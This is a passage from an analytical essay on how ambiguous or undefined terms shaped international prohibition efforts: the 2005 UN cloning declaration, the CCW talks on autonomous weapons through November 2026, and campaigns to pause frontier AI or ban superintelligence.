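The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". If "inasmuch as" means "because", every form is incompatible and states should ban them all. If it means "to the extent that", states should ban only the incompatible forms, and each government can decide which those are. Arsanjani points out that the French and Spanish versions use phrases that mean "to the extent that". China's delegate complained that the Chinese version had mistranslated the words.

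The second ambiguous phrase was "human life". The Costa Rican delegate said that Belgium and Costa Rica had negotiated most of the text, and that Italy had joined them when they got stuck. He said the result was essentially Belgium's language, except for Italy's "small but clever change" from "being" to "life". The change mattered because many people who would not call a five-day-old embryo a human being would agree that it is alive and human. Brazil's delegate objected that "human life" was much broader than the term the committee had used for four years.

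These remarks are in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005), the official account of the legal committee's vote on 18 February 2005. Belgium's main amendment that afternoon would have called plainly for a ban on reproductive cloning, and then for a ban on other forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Belgium thus wanted clear wording on the part that everyone agreed on, but accepted the ambiguous "inasmuch as" for research cloning. The amendment lost by 52 votes to 55, with 42 abstentions, including Germany's. The committee then adopted the declaration by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions.

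The General Assembly approved it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent. Some sources give higher totals in favour because people have added states that missed the vote. The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87, and *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*, by C-Fam, which campaigned for a total ban, gives 90. Even 90 is less than half of the UN's 191 members at the time.

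### Why the ambiguity lost votes

A few states did treat the wording as constructive ambiguity, which each government could read in its own way. Russia voted for the declaration in committee on the understanding that states would prohibit reproductive cloning but could allow research cloning within a suitable legal framework. South Africa, which abstained, thought the language was "deliberately ambiguous" so that it would not restrict countries that wanted to continue their research (United Nations, 2005).

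Most governments that allowed research cloning voted no, and at least ten of the states that opposed the declaration gave its wording as a reason:

- China called the language vague and said that it could be interpreted as banning research cloning.
- Brazil's delegate voted against the text because of its "inaccurate and dubious language".
- South Korea objected that "human life" meant different things in different countries, cultures and religions, and that each state should interpret it for itself.
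- Britain acknowledged that supporters of the text had presented "human life" as ambiguous and that some states had voted on that basis. Its delegate said that he could not in good faith vote for a declaration that people might read as a call for a total ban.

The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) gives the full explanations. The British had a point, because supporters of a total ban immediately claimed that the text backed their position. The American delegate told the committee that the international community had called for laws against all human cloning "without delay". President Bush said that the international community had "now spoken clearly", according to The Washington Times (2005), which also reported that American diplomats had worked for the text behind the scenes. Even the headline of UN News' *General Assembly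 approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) used the broad reading.

A government that accepts ambiguous wording lets its opponents claim the text too, but in a treaty it may get a binding rule in return. The declaration offered Britain and China no comparable benefit, since both had already banned reproductive cloning or publicly opposed it, and the text's main provisions did not plainly condemn it. If they voted yes, they could expect only that campaigners would later quote the declaration against their laboratories. Britain, Belgium, China and Japan all said that it would not change their policies or did not bind them.

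The wording did not cause all the opposition. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning but voted no because it saw no merit in a non-binding text that lacked consensus. Canada also banned all cloning at home, but objected that the text strayed into reproductive rights. OIC members cast more than half of the abstentions in the legal committee, and the organisation objected to the committee voting at all. Germany voted in favour, but its delegate said there was nothing to celebrate because fewer than half the UN's members had voted for the declaration.

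### Where ambiguity worked

European governments had faced the same disagreement in the 1990s but still wrote a treaty. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, which then had about 40 member countries, opened its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* for signature, and it came into force in 2001. Article 1 prohibits any attempt to produce a human being who is "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". It defines "genetically identical" as having the same genes in the cell nucleus, but it does not define "human being". The protocol therefore bans reproductive cloning, but it bans research cloning only if an embryo is a human being.

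The drafters of the Council of Europe's cloning protocol deliberately left "human being" undefined, and a 1997 headline in the trade publication BioCentury called the protocol "vaguely defined". The *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) leaves the scope of "human being" to domestic law. When the Netherlands signed the protocol, it declared that it understood the term to mean only a person who has been born. Greece's delegate told the UN in 2004 that her country's bioethics committee read the protocol as allowing research cloning. On the same day, Portugal's delegate cited the protocol in support of a total ban.

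The table compares the European protocol with the texts that governments discussed at the UN.

| Text | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning | Would it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European protocol, 1998 | Banned | Depends on how each state defines "human being" | Yes |
| French and German proposal, 2001 | Banned | Left for later | Yes |
| Costa Rican draft, 2004 | Banned | Banned | Yes |
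| Belgian draft, 2004 | Banned | Each state must ban, suspend or regulate it | Yes |
| UN declaration, 2005 | States should ban it, though the main provisions do not name it | Depends on the reading of "inasmuch as" and "human life" | No |

The European protocol and the UN declaration are both ambiguous about research cloning. Unlike the declaration, the protocol firmly banned what everyone wanted to ban, and its explanatory report let each country decide the rest. The report is not legally authoritative, but the Dutch and the Greeks could rely on it. South Korea asked for the same freedom at the UN, but the declaration did not mention it.

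The Europeans also had an easier task, because their ambiguous wording had to cover less disagreement than there was at the UN. The protocol supplements a 1997 convention on biomedicine, and only states that sign the convention can join. Article 18 of that convention already forbids creating human embryos for research, so the drafters could leave much of the argument over research cloning to it. Countries that could not accept Article 18 stayed out of both treaties. Britain was also outside, and in 1999 a minister told Parliament that the government fully supported the principles of the cloning protocol but would not sign the convention while it was still consulting on its provisions.

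Some delegations suggested using the European formula at the UN, with national law defining "human beings". Arsanjani reports that supporters of a total ban rejected it. They wanted to stop research cloning in countries such as Britain, and the clause would have let Britain define the term in a way that allowed it. Ambiguous wording can settle a dispute only if each side can accept what the other does under its own reading.

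### Congress and UNESCO

The United States Congress had the same argument and also failed to pass a ban. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to make all human cloning a crime, after rejecting an amendment that would have allowed research cloning. It passed a similar bill in February 2003 by 241 to 155. In the Senate, Sam Brownback led the supporters of a total ban, while a group that included Orrin Hatch and Dianne Feinstein wanted to outlaw only reproductive cloning. Neither group had enough votes, and no bill became law. Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, also helped opponents of a total ban at the UN, where Singapore's delegate cited him in the 2004 debate. The United States therefore had no federal law against cloning a baby, even though it had sought the broadest international ban.

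Even the United States was divided over the federal government's position. In November 2004, while the legal committee was still discussing a treaty, Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity in 1997. Starting in 2008, its bioethics committee spent about three years studying whether governments should try again for a treaty, but governments did not start negotiations. By then research cloning mattered less to scientists, who had learned in 2007 to turn ordinary human skin cells into stem cells without making an embryo. In 2015 the committee recommended a binding international ban on reproductive cloning alone, much as France and Germany had proposed in 2001, but no such treaty has followed.

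## Autonomous weapons

When diplomats took up autonomous weapons in 2014, they disagreed about what they were discussing. Diplomats who argued about cloning had agreed on what a cloned embryo was. The autonomous weapons talks produced a common description only in September 2026. Eleven weeks later, a clear majority of the diplomats wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but they left without a mandate to do so.

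### What "killer robots" left open

A group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, began warning about autonomous weapons in 2009. Governments took more notice after Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots" in 2012. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which asked for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

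The slogan was a vague demand that did not specify how much a robot had to do by itself, or whether it had to kill people rather than just wreck empty vehicles. It was also unclear whether campaigners wanted to outlaw weapons already in service. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Nobody picks the individual target in either case, but few people think of an anti-missile gun when they hear "killer robot".

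People who hear about autonomous weapons are likely to think of the Terminator, whose picture usually accompanied news stories about them. The image drew attention to the campaign for a ban, but it also made the weapons easier to dismiss as imaginary. Britain and China both defined autonomous weapons in terms that described a machine nobody had built. In April 2018 China circulated a paper listing five features of an autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. China seemed at the time to favour a ban on using autonomous weapons, but under its own definition it would have given up almost nothing.

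### From machines to functions

The Pentagon already had a more practical definition. Under a 2012 directive, a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *So just what is a killer robot*, an article from the US Air Force's university, traces the most common definition to this directive. The campaign and the ICRC later adopted much the same test. It concerns what a weapon does, so nobody has to decide how intelligent a machine must be to qualify.

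The functional definition made the campaign's demand clearer but also much broader, since it covers the Harpy and the ships' guns, which few governments would give up. Campaigners needed a way to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses, and the British group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control", which requires people to keep real control over the use of force, whatever the weapon.

The phrase has no agreed definition, and how much control people have depends partly on the circumstances. A commander who sends a Harpy drone for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships has a good idea of what it will hit, but one who leaves it over a city all day does not. A test of control can therefore allow the first use and forbid the second, which a list of banned machines cannot do. But the test leaves governments to argue about how much control is enough.

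### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer concluded that the campaign was using a strategy designed for other weapons. Sauer was a sympathetic critic, as he belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They drew on earlier research into how new international norms arise, according to which successful campaigns describe the problem simply and emotionally, connect it to rules that people already accept, win over influential organisations and governments, and choose a suitable place to negotiate. Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign on these points with those against blinding lasers and landmines.

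| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which sounds like science fiction |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Existing principle to build on | No unnecessary suffering | Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians | Human control, not yet a legal rule |
| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None by 2020 |

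The campaign did well at raising awareness, supplying expertise and building a coalition. Its main difficulty, in their view, was that it treated autonomy as a category of weapon, when it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A crew can let a system work by itself on one task and control it closely on another. From the outside, an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Campaigners therefore had no specific object to point to, as they had with landmines.

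They also thought the campaign relied too heavily on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better software might solve that problem. They advised campaigners to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. They also recommended that campaigners replace the demand for a ban with a demand for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control. They wanted campaigners to stay in the CCW but press it to take decisions by majority, since the convention itself does not clearly require consensus.

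Both of the earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison can show what they had in common but not whether failed campaigns shared those features. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that the comparison cannot show which elements matter most. The advice about a positive duty rests more on their argument about autonomy than on the two cases, and that argument is persuasive. A duty of control applies to any weapon, so negotiators don't need to agree on which machines belong to a forbidden class.

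### The campaign's answer

The campaign had already moved in this direction, as Rosert and Sauer noted. In a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty, it proposed a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on systems that by their nature raise fundamental moral or legal problems, and rules to keep people in control of all other systems. The campaign kept the name "Stop Killer Robots" while asking for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations.

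Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) still calls for a ban, but on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those that target people. Like the landmine treaty, this ban would depend on what the weapon targets. A drone that hunts radars could remain legal under rules on control, while one that hunts soldiers could not. A ban based on targets is easier to explain than one based on the degree of autonomy, though a drone that recognises vehicles will also kill the people inside them.

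In the same paper, the campaign warned that governments risked playing down the wider importance of human control by concentrating on compliance with existing law. This bears on Rosert and Sauer's advice, because a duty is easier than a ban for unwilling governments to accept, but also easier for them to reword until it adds little.

The campaign disagreed less about where to negotiate. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, argued in World Politics Review that campaigners used the CCW to recruit friendly governments and did not expect to persuade those with a veto. Thirty CCW members supported a ban in 2020, and by 2026 the campaign's researchers counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. A binding instrument could be much weaker than a ban, which may partly explain the higher count. Carpenter also found that activists disagreed over whether to ban all autonomous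 weapons or only those aimed at people, and that unwilling governments exploited the division.

### The experts' text

After three years of informal meetings, CCW members assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which first met in 2017. In 2023 they told the group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, a 2024 article, calls this mandate weak and unambitious. Still, it gave the Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, a basis for drafting a text, which he revised between sessions.

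By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had made fairly clear most of what the slogan left open in 2013. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if someone uses it only to destroy objects. The status of existing weapons remained unclear, because the draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any.

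The prohibitions in the draft repeated existing law. States were not to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war, but armies are already forbidden to use such weapons, autonomous or not. The more original part was a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which replaced "meaningful human control". Under it, states "should" limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and make sure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. They should also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this means that armies should not aim them at soldiers, but it is a recommendation and not a ban.

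Delegates spent much of the September 2025 session discussing what the phrase about judgement and control meant (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). A month later, in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) still listed the definition and human control among the main disagreements, and thought the group might well not reach consensus.

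The group reached consensus on 4 September 2026. Its final report describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it, in a way that results in loss of life. Governments that had offered definitions as far apart as China's and the Pentagon's accepted this description.

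In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that the delegations agreed on much. The chairman presented "operating together" as a rewording of "functionally integrated" that delegations were less likely to interpret in different ways. Sari thinks it is considerably looser. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated. They might still be "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and the launcher that fires may change from one attack to the next. On Sari's reading, it would not always be possible to say in advance which of these parts make up the autonomous weapon.

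SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the group's earlier wording would not cover software that only advises people on targets, the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Under the looser new wording, a government could argue that a program that feeds data to an autonomous weapon is part of the weapon. Some delegations may have accepted the new wording because it is ambiguous.

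The report became weaker in other respects during the final session. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports, citing a Washington Post investigation, that the two countries' representatives had provisions on ethics and oversight taken out. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the report does not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states had endorsed the group's text as a basis for negotiating, but did so before the last week's cuts. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members.

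### Six days in Geneva

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute about who could speak. The CCW had long let observers such as the European Union take the floor, but Russia objected and held up the agenda. To get around its veto, delegates continued the talks informally, without the observers. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, adds that the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

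Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to JURIST. Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and about a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year. The table shows how the wording changed after that, as reported by Løvold, who favours a treaty.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
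|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
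| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. Anyone who preferred "consider and formulate", the wording of the 2023 mandate, was in effect proposing to repeat the previous three years. Delegates also disagreed about whether a new text should create any law. Under one heavily qualified sentence, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" the existing rules and add new ones only "where necessary". Hardly anyone seemed to know what Friday's "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty.

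Russia objected to "negotiate" throughout. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. In the early hours of Saturday, Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have indicated the instrument's purpose, and both terms were removed. The United States wanted voluntary norms, so it cared most about the words that would have made the result binding.

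Some of the pressure over what to call the agreement came from governments closer to the middle. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, much like the formula that appeared on Friday night. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, and the word "instrument" remained. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

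Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The chair's compromise was ready at 4:30 a.m. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the compromise was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work.

### Why there is still no treaty

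Undefined terms slowed negotiations in the early years. While governments were comparing robots that might exist in 2050 with missiles they already owned, anyone who wanted no rules could sound reasonable by asking for more discussion. There is still no agreed measure of human control, so a government that does not want rules can keep asking what the term means.

But vagueness does not explain what happened in November. Every member had accepted an imperfect description of the weapons in September, and the reported disputes at the conference were about whether to negotiate, whether the result would be binding and whether it would contain prohibitions. Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have offered to sign in return for a different definition, as Clinton did over landmines. Russia's stated argument was that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and no definition of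 them would answer that. The usual definition comes from a US directive, so the United States had less reason than anyone to be confused.

The consensus rule explains that week's outcome more directly. Under majority voting, the conference would probably have adopted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The rule also shaped what the majority was willing to propose, because each concession on Friday night was meant to win over two governments. But the rule did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers, so it matters only when a government is determined to use it to block agreement.

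Military interests best explain why governments did. Perry's officials could find no requirement for blinding lasers in 1995. By contrast, armies are already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. During the conference, Russia cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Military interests also help explain why the totals of supporters are misleading. Of the 26 countries that Automated Decision Research identified as speaking most often at the March 2026 session, only 13 supported a legal instrument, while eight did not and five had not declared a position.

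Neither military interests nor the veto can explain why the supporters have not written a treaty by themselves, since the landmine treaty went ahead without Russia, China and the United States. Rosert and Sauer put the difference down to leadership, because no government had done for autonomous weapons what Canada did for mines. Carpenter thought that finding such a government was the main task left. The original vagueness may have done some lasting harm by making it harder for a government to lead. In 1996 Canada could tell its army which weapons it would lose, while a government leading a campaign against killer robots in 2014 could not have done so. This is hard to prove, because potential leaders may also have been unwilling to offend Washington or to give up drones they expected to need.

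The supporters could also propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the CCW, an option they have not yet used. Any member can make such a proposal, and the UN Secretary-General must then call a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65, and 70 members had endorsed the experts' text by September. Russia could attend the conference and would presumably argue that decisions there should also require consensus.

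## Public calls to pause AI or prohibit superintelligence

Unlike the weapons campaigners, most people who have called for a halt to frontier AI since 2023 want one that could eventually end, so they have needed to specify the conditions for ending it. They have also had to define a technology that changes every few months. None of their calls had produced a treaty by December 2026, though some of the companies that build frontier AI had begun to talk about slowing down.

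### Six months and GPT-4

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models.

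The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but they could go on selling and studying the ones they had. It was clear which activity should stop, but less clear which models the pause covered, because there is no unit for how powerful a model is. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called the demand "specific" and described it as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Size can be measured, but a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developers train it better. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so a rival could not have checked its plans against either wording.

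The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". Like the balloon ban of 1899, the pause was tied only to a period of time, but "at least" left open what should happen after six months.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Many observers thought one would have changed little, because the companies needed more than six months to prepare to train their next big model.

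### Five meanings of "pause"

Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose supporters include many people worried about AI, organised an online debate about pausing it. Nearly everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted their views into five groups:

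- A simple pause would start soon and last six months or somewhat longer.
- A surgical pause would wait until companies were about to build dangerous AI, when safety researchers would have the best models to study. It would last no longer than the West's lead over China.
- Supporters of a regulatory pause wanted to stop until governments had an agency that could approve new models, as drug regulators approve medicines.
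- A total stop might last for decades. Its supporters feared that advanced AI would deceive any regulator.
- Others wanted no pause at all.

The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for it. Alexander's explanation is that the letter was a compromise nobody really supported, and that people signed it to show support for one of the positions it lay between. Governments had signed the Oslo declaration on cluster munitions for largely similar reasons, but they then negotiated the details under a deadline. The people who signed the letter had no follow-up meeting.

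In *What's in a Pause?*, the policy researcher David Manheim (2023) argued that it means little to agree or disagree with "a policy that has no details". He left the full list of banned models for diplomats and technical experts to negotiate, but proposed that, as a first step, every country pass a law that would ban any system larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. He thought a voluntary six-month pause was a distraction, but credited the letter with widening the range of policies that people were willing to discuss.

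After the debate, Manheim wrote that he was most surprised by "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought that many opponents were arguing against something the supporters had not proposed. A vague demand lets opponents pick its least attractive version and argue against that. The weapons campaigns faced this problem only occasionally, as when ministers dismissed "killer robots" as science fiction.

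Some participants thought a pause would make matters worse. The researcher Nora Belrose predicted that laboratories would move to less careful countries that had no pause. She also expected companies to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by training models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Others worried that chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies could make one sudden jump when it ended, which might be more dangerous than gradual progress. Matthew Barnett feared that a temporary pause would become permanent, as some earlier moratoriums had.

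No country has paused, so these predictions are untested. The sudden jump is a danger mainly if governments stop model training, leave chip-making alone and then lift the pause all at once. Better wording might deal with Belrose's point about loopholes, but even a perfectly drafted ban would face the problem of countries that refuse to join.

### PauseAI's proposal

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) made a more exact demand. It wants governments to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), or if its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. The pause would therefore cover even a small, efficiently trained model that its developers expected to be more capable than GPT-4. It would not cover narrow systems, such as those that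 help diagnose cancer from images.

An inspector could check the first two criteria. The third depends on the developer's forecast before training starts, and a developer who wants to go ahead has a reason to forecast low. The proposal is also slightly inconsistent. PauseAI wants an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to approve training runs above a certain size. Its example of that size, one billion parameters, is a thousandth of its own threshold for a dangerous model.

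PauseAI wants all UN member states to sign the treaty. It would allow the paused AI systems once people "know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. The group accepts that researchers may never learn to control such systems, and says governments should then never allow them. The pause could therefore be permanent, as Barnett worried, though PauseAI openly acknowledges this.

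The proposal also goes well beyond training runs. Because training gets cheaper every year, PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and even the improvement of chips. Supporters would not learn of these limits from a slogan about pausing giant experiments.

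### Red lines without the lines

In September 2025, as leaders met for the UN General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organisations asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed the call, including ten Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

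CeSIA's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) has a deadline and calls for enforcement, but it does not specify the red lines. The organisers give examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and banning systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. They endorse none of these examples and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

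Readers' replies to the announcement soon showed how hard those definitions would be to write. One objected that a ban on self-replication might cover evolutionary algorithms, ordinary programs that copy and vary possible solutions to a problem. Another answered that such copies stay inside one program and do no harm. A third asked what a ban on self-improvement would mean for companies that already used AI to write code and design experiments. If the ban covered only fully autonomous improvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

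The organisers considered mentioning human extinction but decided against it because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which their early signatories had found more concrete. Diplomats in Geneva had already argued about that phrase for years without defining it.

CeSIA's historical examples are weaker than they look. The organisers credit the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning with establishing a "crucial global norm" against reproductive cloning, but the declaration's main provisions do not name reproductive cloning.

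Bengio presented the red lines call to the UN Security Council that same week. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026. They also hoped that by the end of that year either the General Assembly or a group of willing ministers would invite negotiations on a treaty.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued another call, this time a single sentence, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in" for resuming it. The full wording is in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

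Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories of a call to ban superintelligence who rarely agree on other issues, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

In a short introduction, the organisers described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This defines superintelligence by what it can do, and nobody can be sure that a system will meet the definition until someone has built it. The Statement also leaves open what "development" covers. A company could train a series of stronger models and claim to respect the prohibition until the last one, on the grounds that none of the earlier models was superintelligent.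 Campaigners could reply that the whole series was development. The wording allows both readings, and lawyers and researchers have since tried to write an unambiguous version.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the federal government, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). American campaigners now have to explain which superintelligence they mean, because under the new terminology the Statement would prohibit the development of AI in general, although nobody seriously reads it that way. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that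 some agencies were still writing "AI" and that people were still confused about the definition.

The table breaks the four calls into their parts.

| Call | What it covers | Acts | Threshold | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Systems stronger than GPT-4 | Training | "More powerful" than GPT-4, or "larger" in the organisers' explanation | After "at least 6 months" |
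| PauseAI, 2024 | General AI systems | Training and deployment | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or expected capability above GPT-4 | When people can build such systems safely and control them democratically, which may be never |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | For later talks to decide | Development, deployment or use, depending on the red line | For later talks to decide | No end |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Development | Outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks | After scientific consensus and public buy-in |

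### Who decides that it is safe

In March 2026 Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, put a list of questions to people who wanted to pause or stop AI. The list appears in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*. Ball asked what specific measure would have to be satisfied before the United States and China could lift a pause if they agreed to one, who would decide whether it was satisfied, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed about that.

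The Statement's two conditions do not resolve his objection. Scientists in rival countries may disagree, and a government that wants to resume can usually find some who think it is safe. "Public buy-in" could mean a vote, an opinion poll or a decision by parliament, and it is unclear how anyone would measure it in China. If both governments had to agree before either could resume, each would have a veto over the other. The CCW's consensus rule also gives states a veto, but there it has kept a ban from starting, whereas here it would keep one in place. If each government could judge for itself, the ban would last only until the less cautious one was satisfied.

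Ball's other questions were about enforcement. He asked whether the United States would need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories and laboratories in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers. He noted that such measures are common in autocracies and wondered whether the agreement really had to include every country able to host a large data centre. These objections would also apply to a precisely worded treaty, which would make the burdens easier to see and perhaps harder to accept.

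Supporters of a pause have partial answers. PauseAI would leave the decision to an international agency, which it wants every UN member to join. It also points out that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, so inspectors could track chips instead of people. Manheim wanted safety experts to join the governing body and relax the rules for one type of system at a time, as they agreed that each was safe. Both proposals identify who would decide, but neither explains what evidence would be sufficient.

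Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a different approach. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This proposal includes a plan for what to do if China won't agree, though policymakers in Washington could easily argue over whether China "seems determined" to race.

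Other advocates reply that these questions come too early. The Future of Life Institute presented the Statement as a way to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Drafting would follow once politicians could see the support. CeSIA's organisers wanted the broadest, most influential coalition possible and thought more detail would shrink it. Holly Elmore, who led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, argued that people in most Western countries dislike AI and that democratic politics therefore favours campaigners who appeal directly to the public. Some supporters care less about any future law than about making work at AI companies seem shameful.

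The argument for postponing definitions has some force at the start of a campaign, but it is weaker if nobody has arranged for the drafting. Norway also postponed the definition of a banned cluster bomb, but it had a deadline, three more conferences scheduled and a government in charge. The red lines call had only a deadline. The Statement had none of these, and its organisers could not supply a government by themselves.

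### What the polls asked

The reply about a mandate depends on public support. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans supported a pause. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025), an online post about the Statement, reports polling by the Statement's organisers in which 64 percent agreed with the Statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

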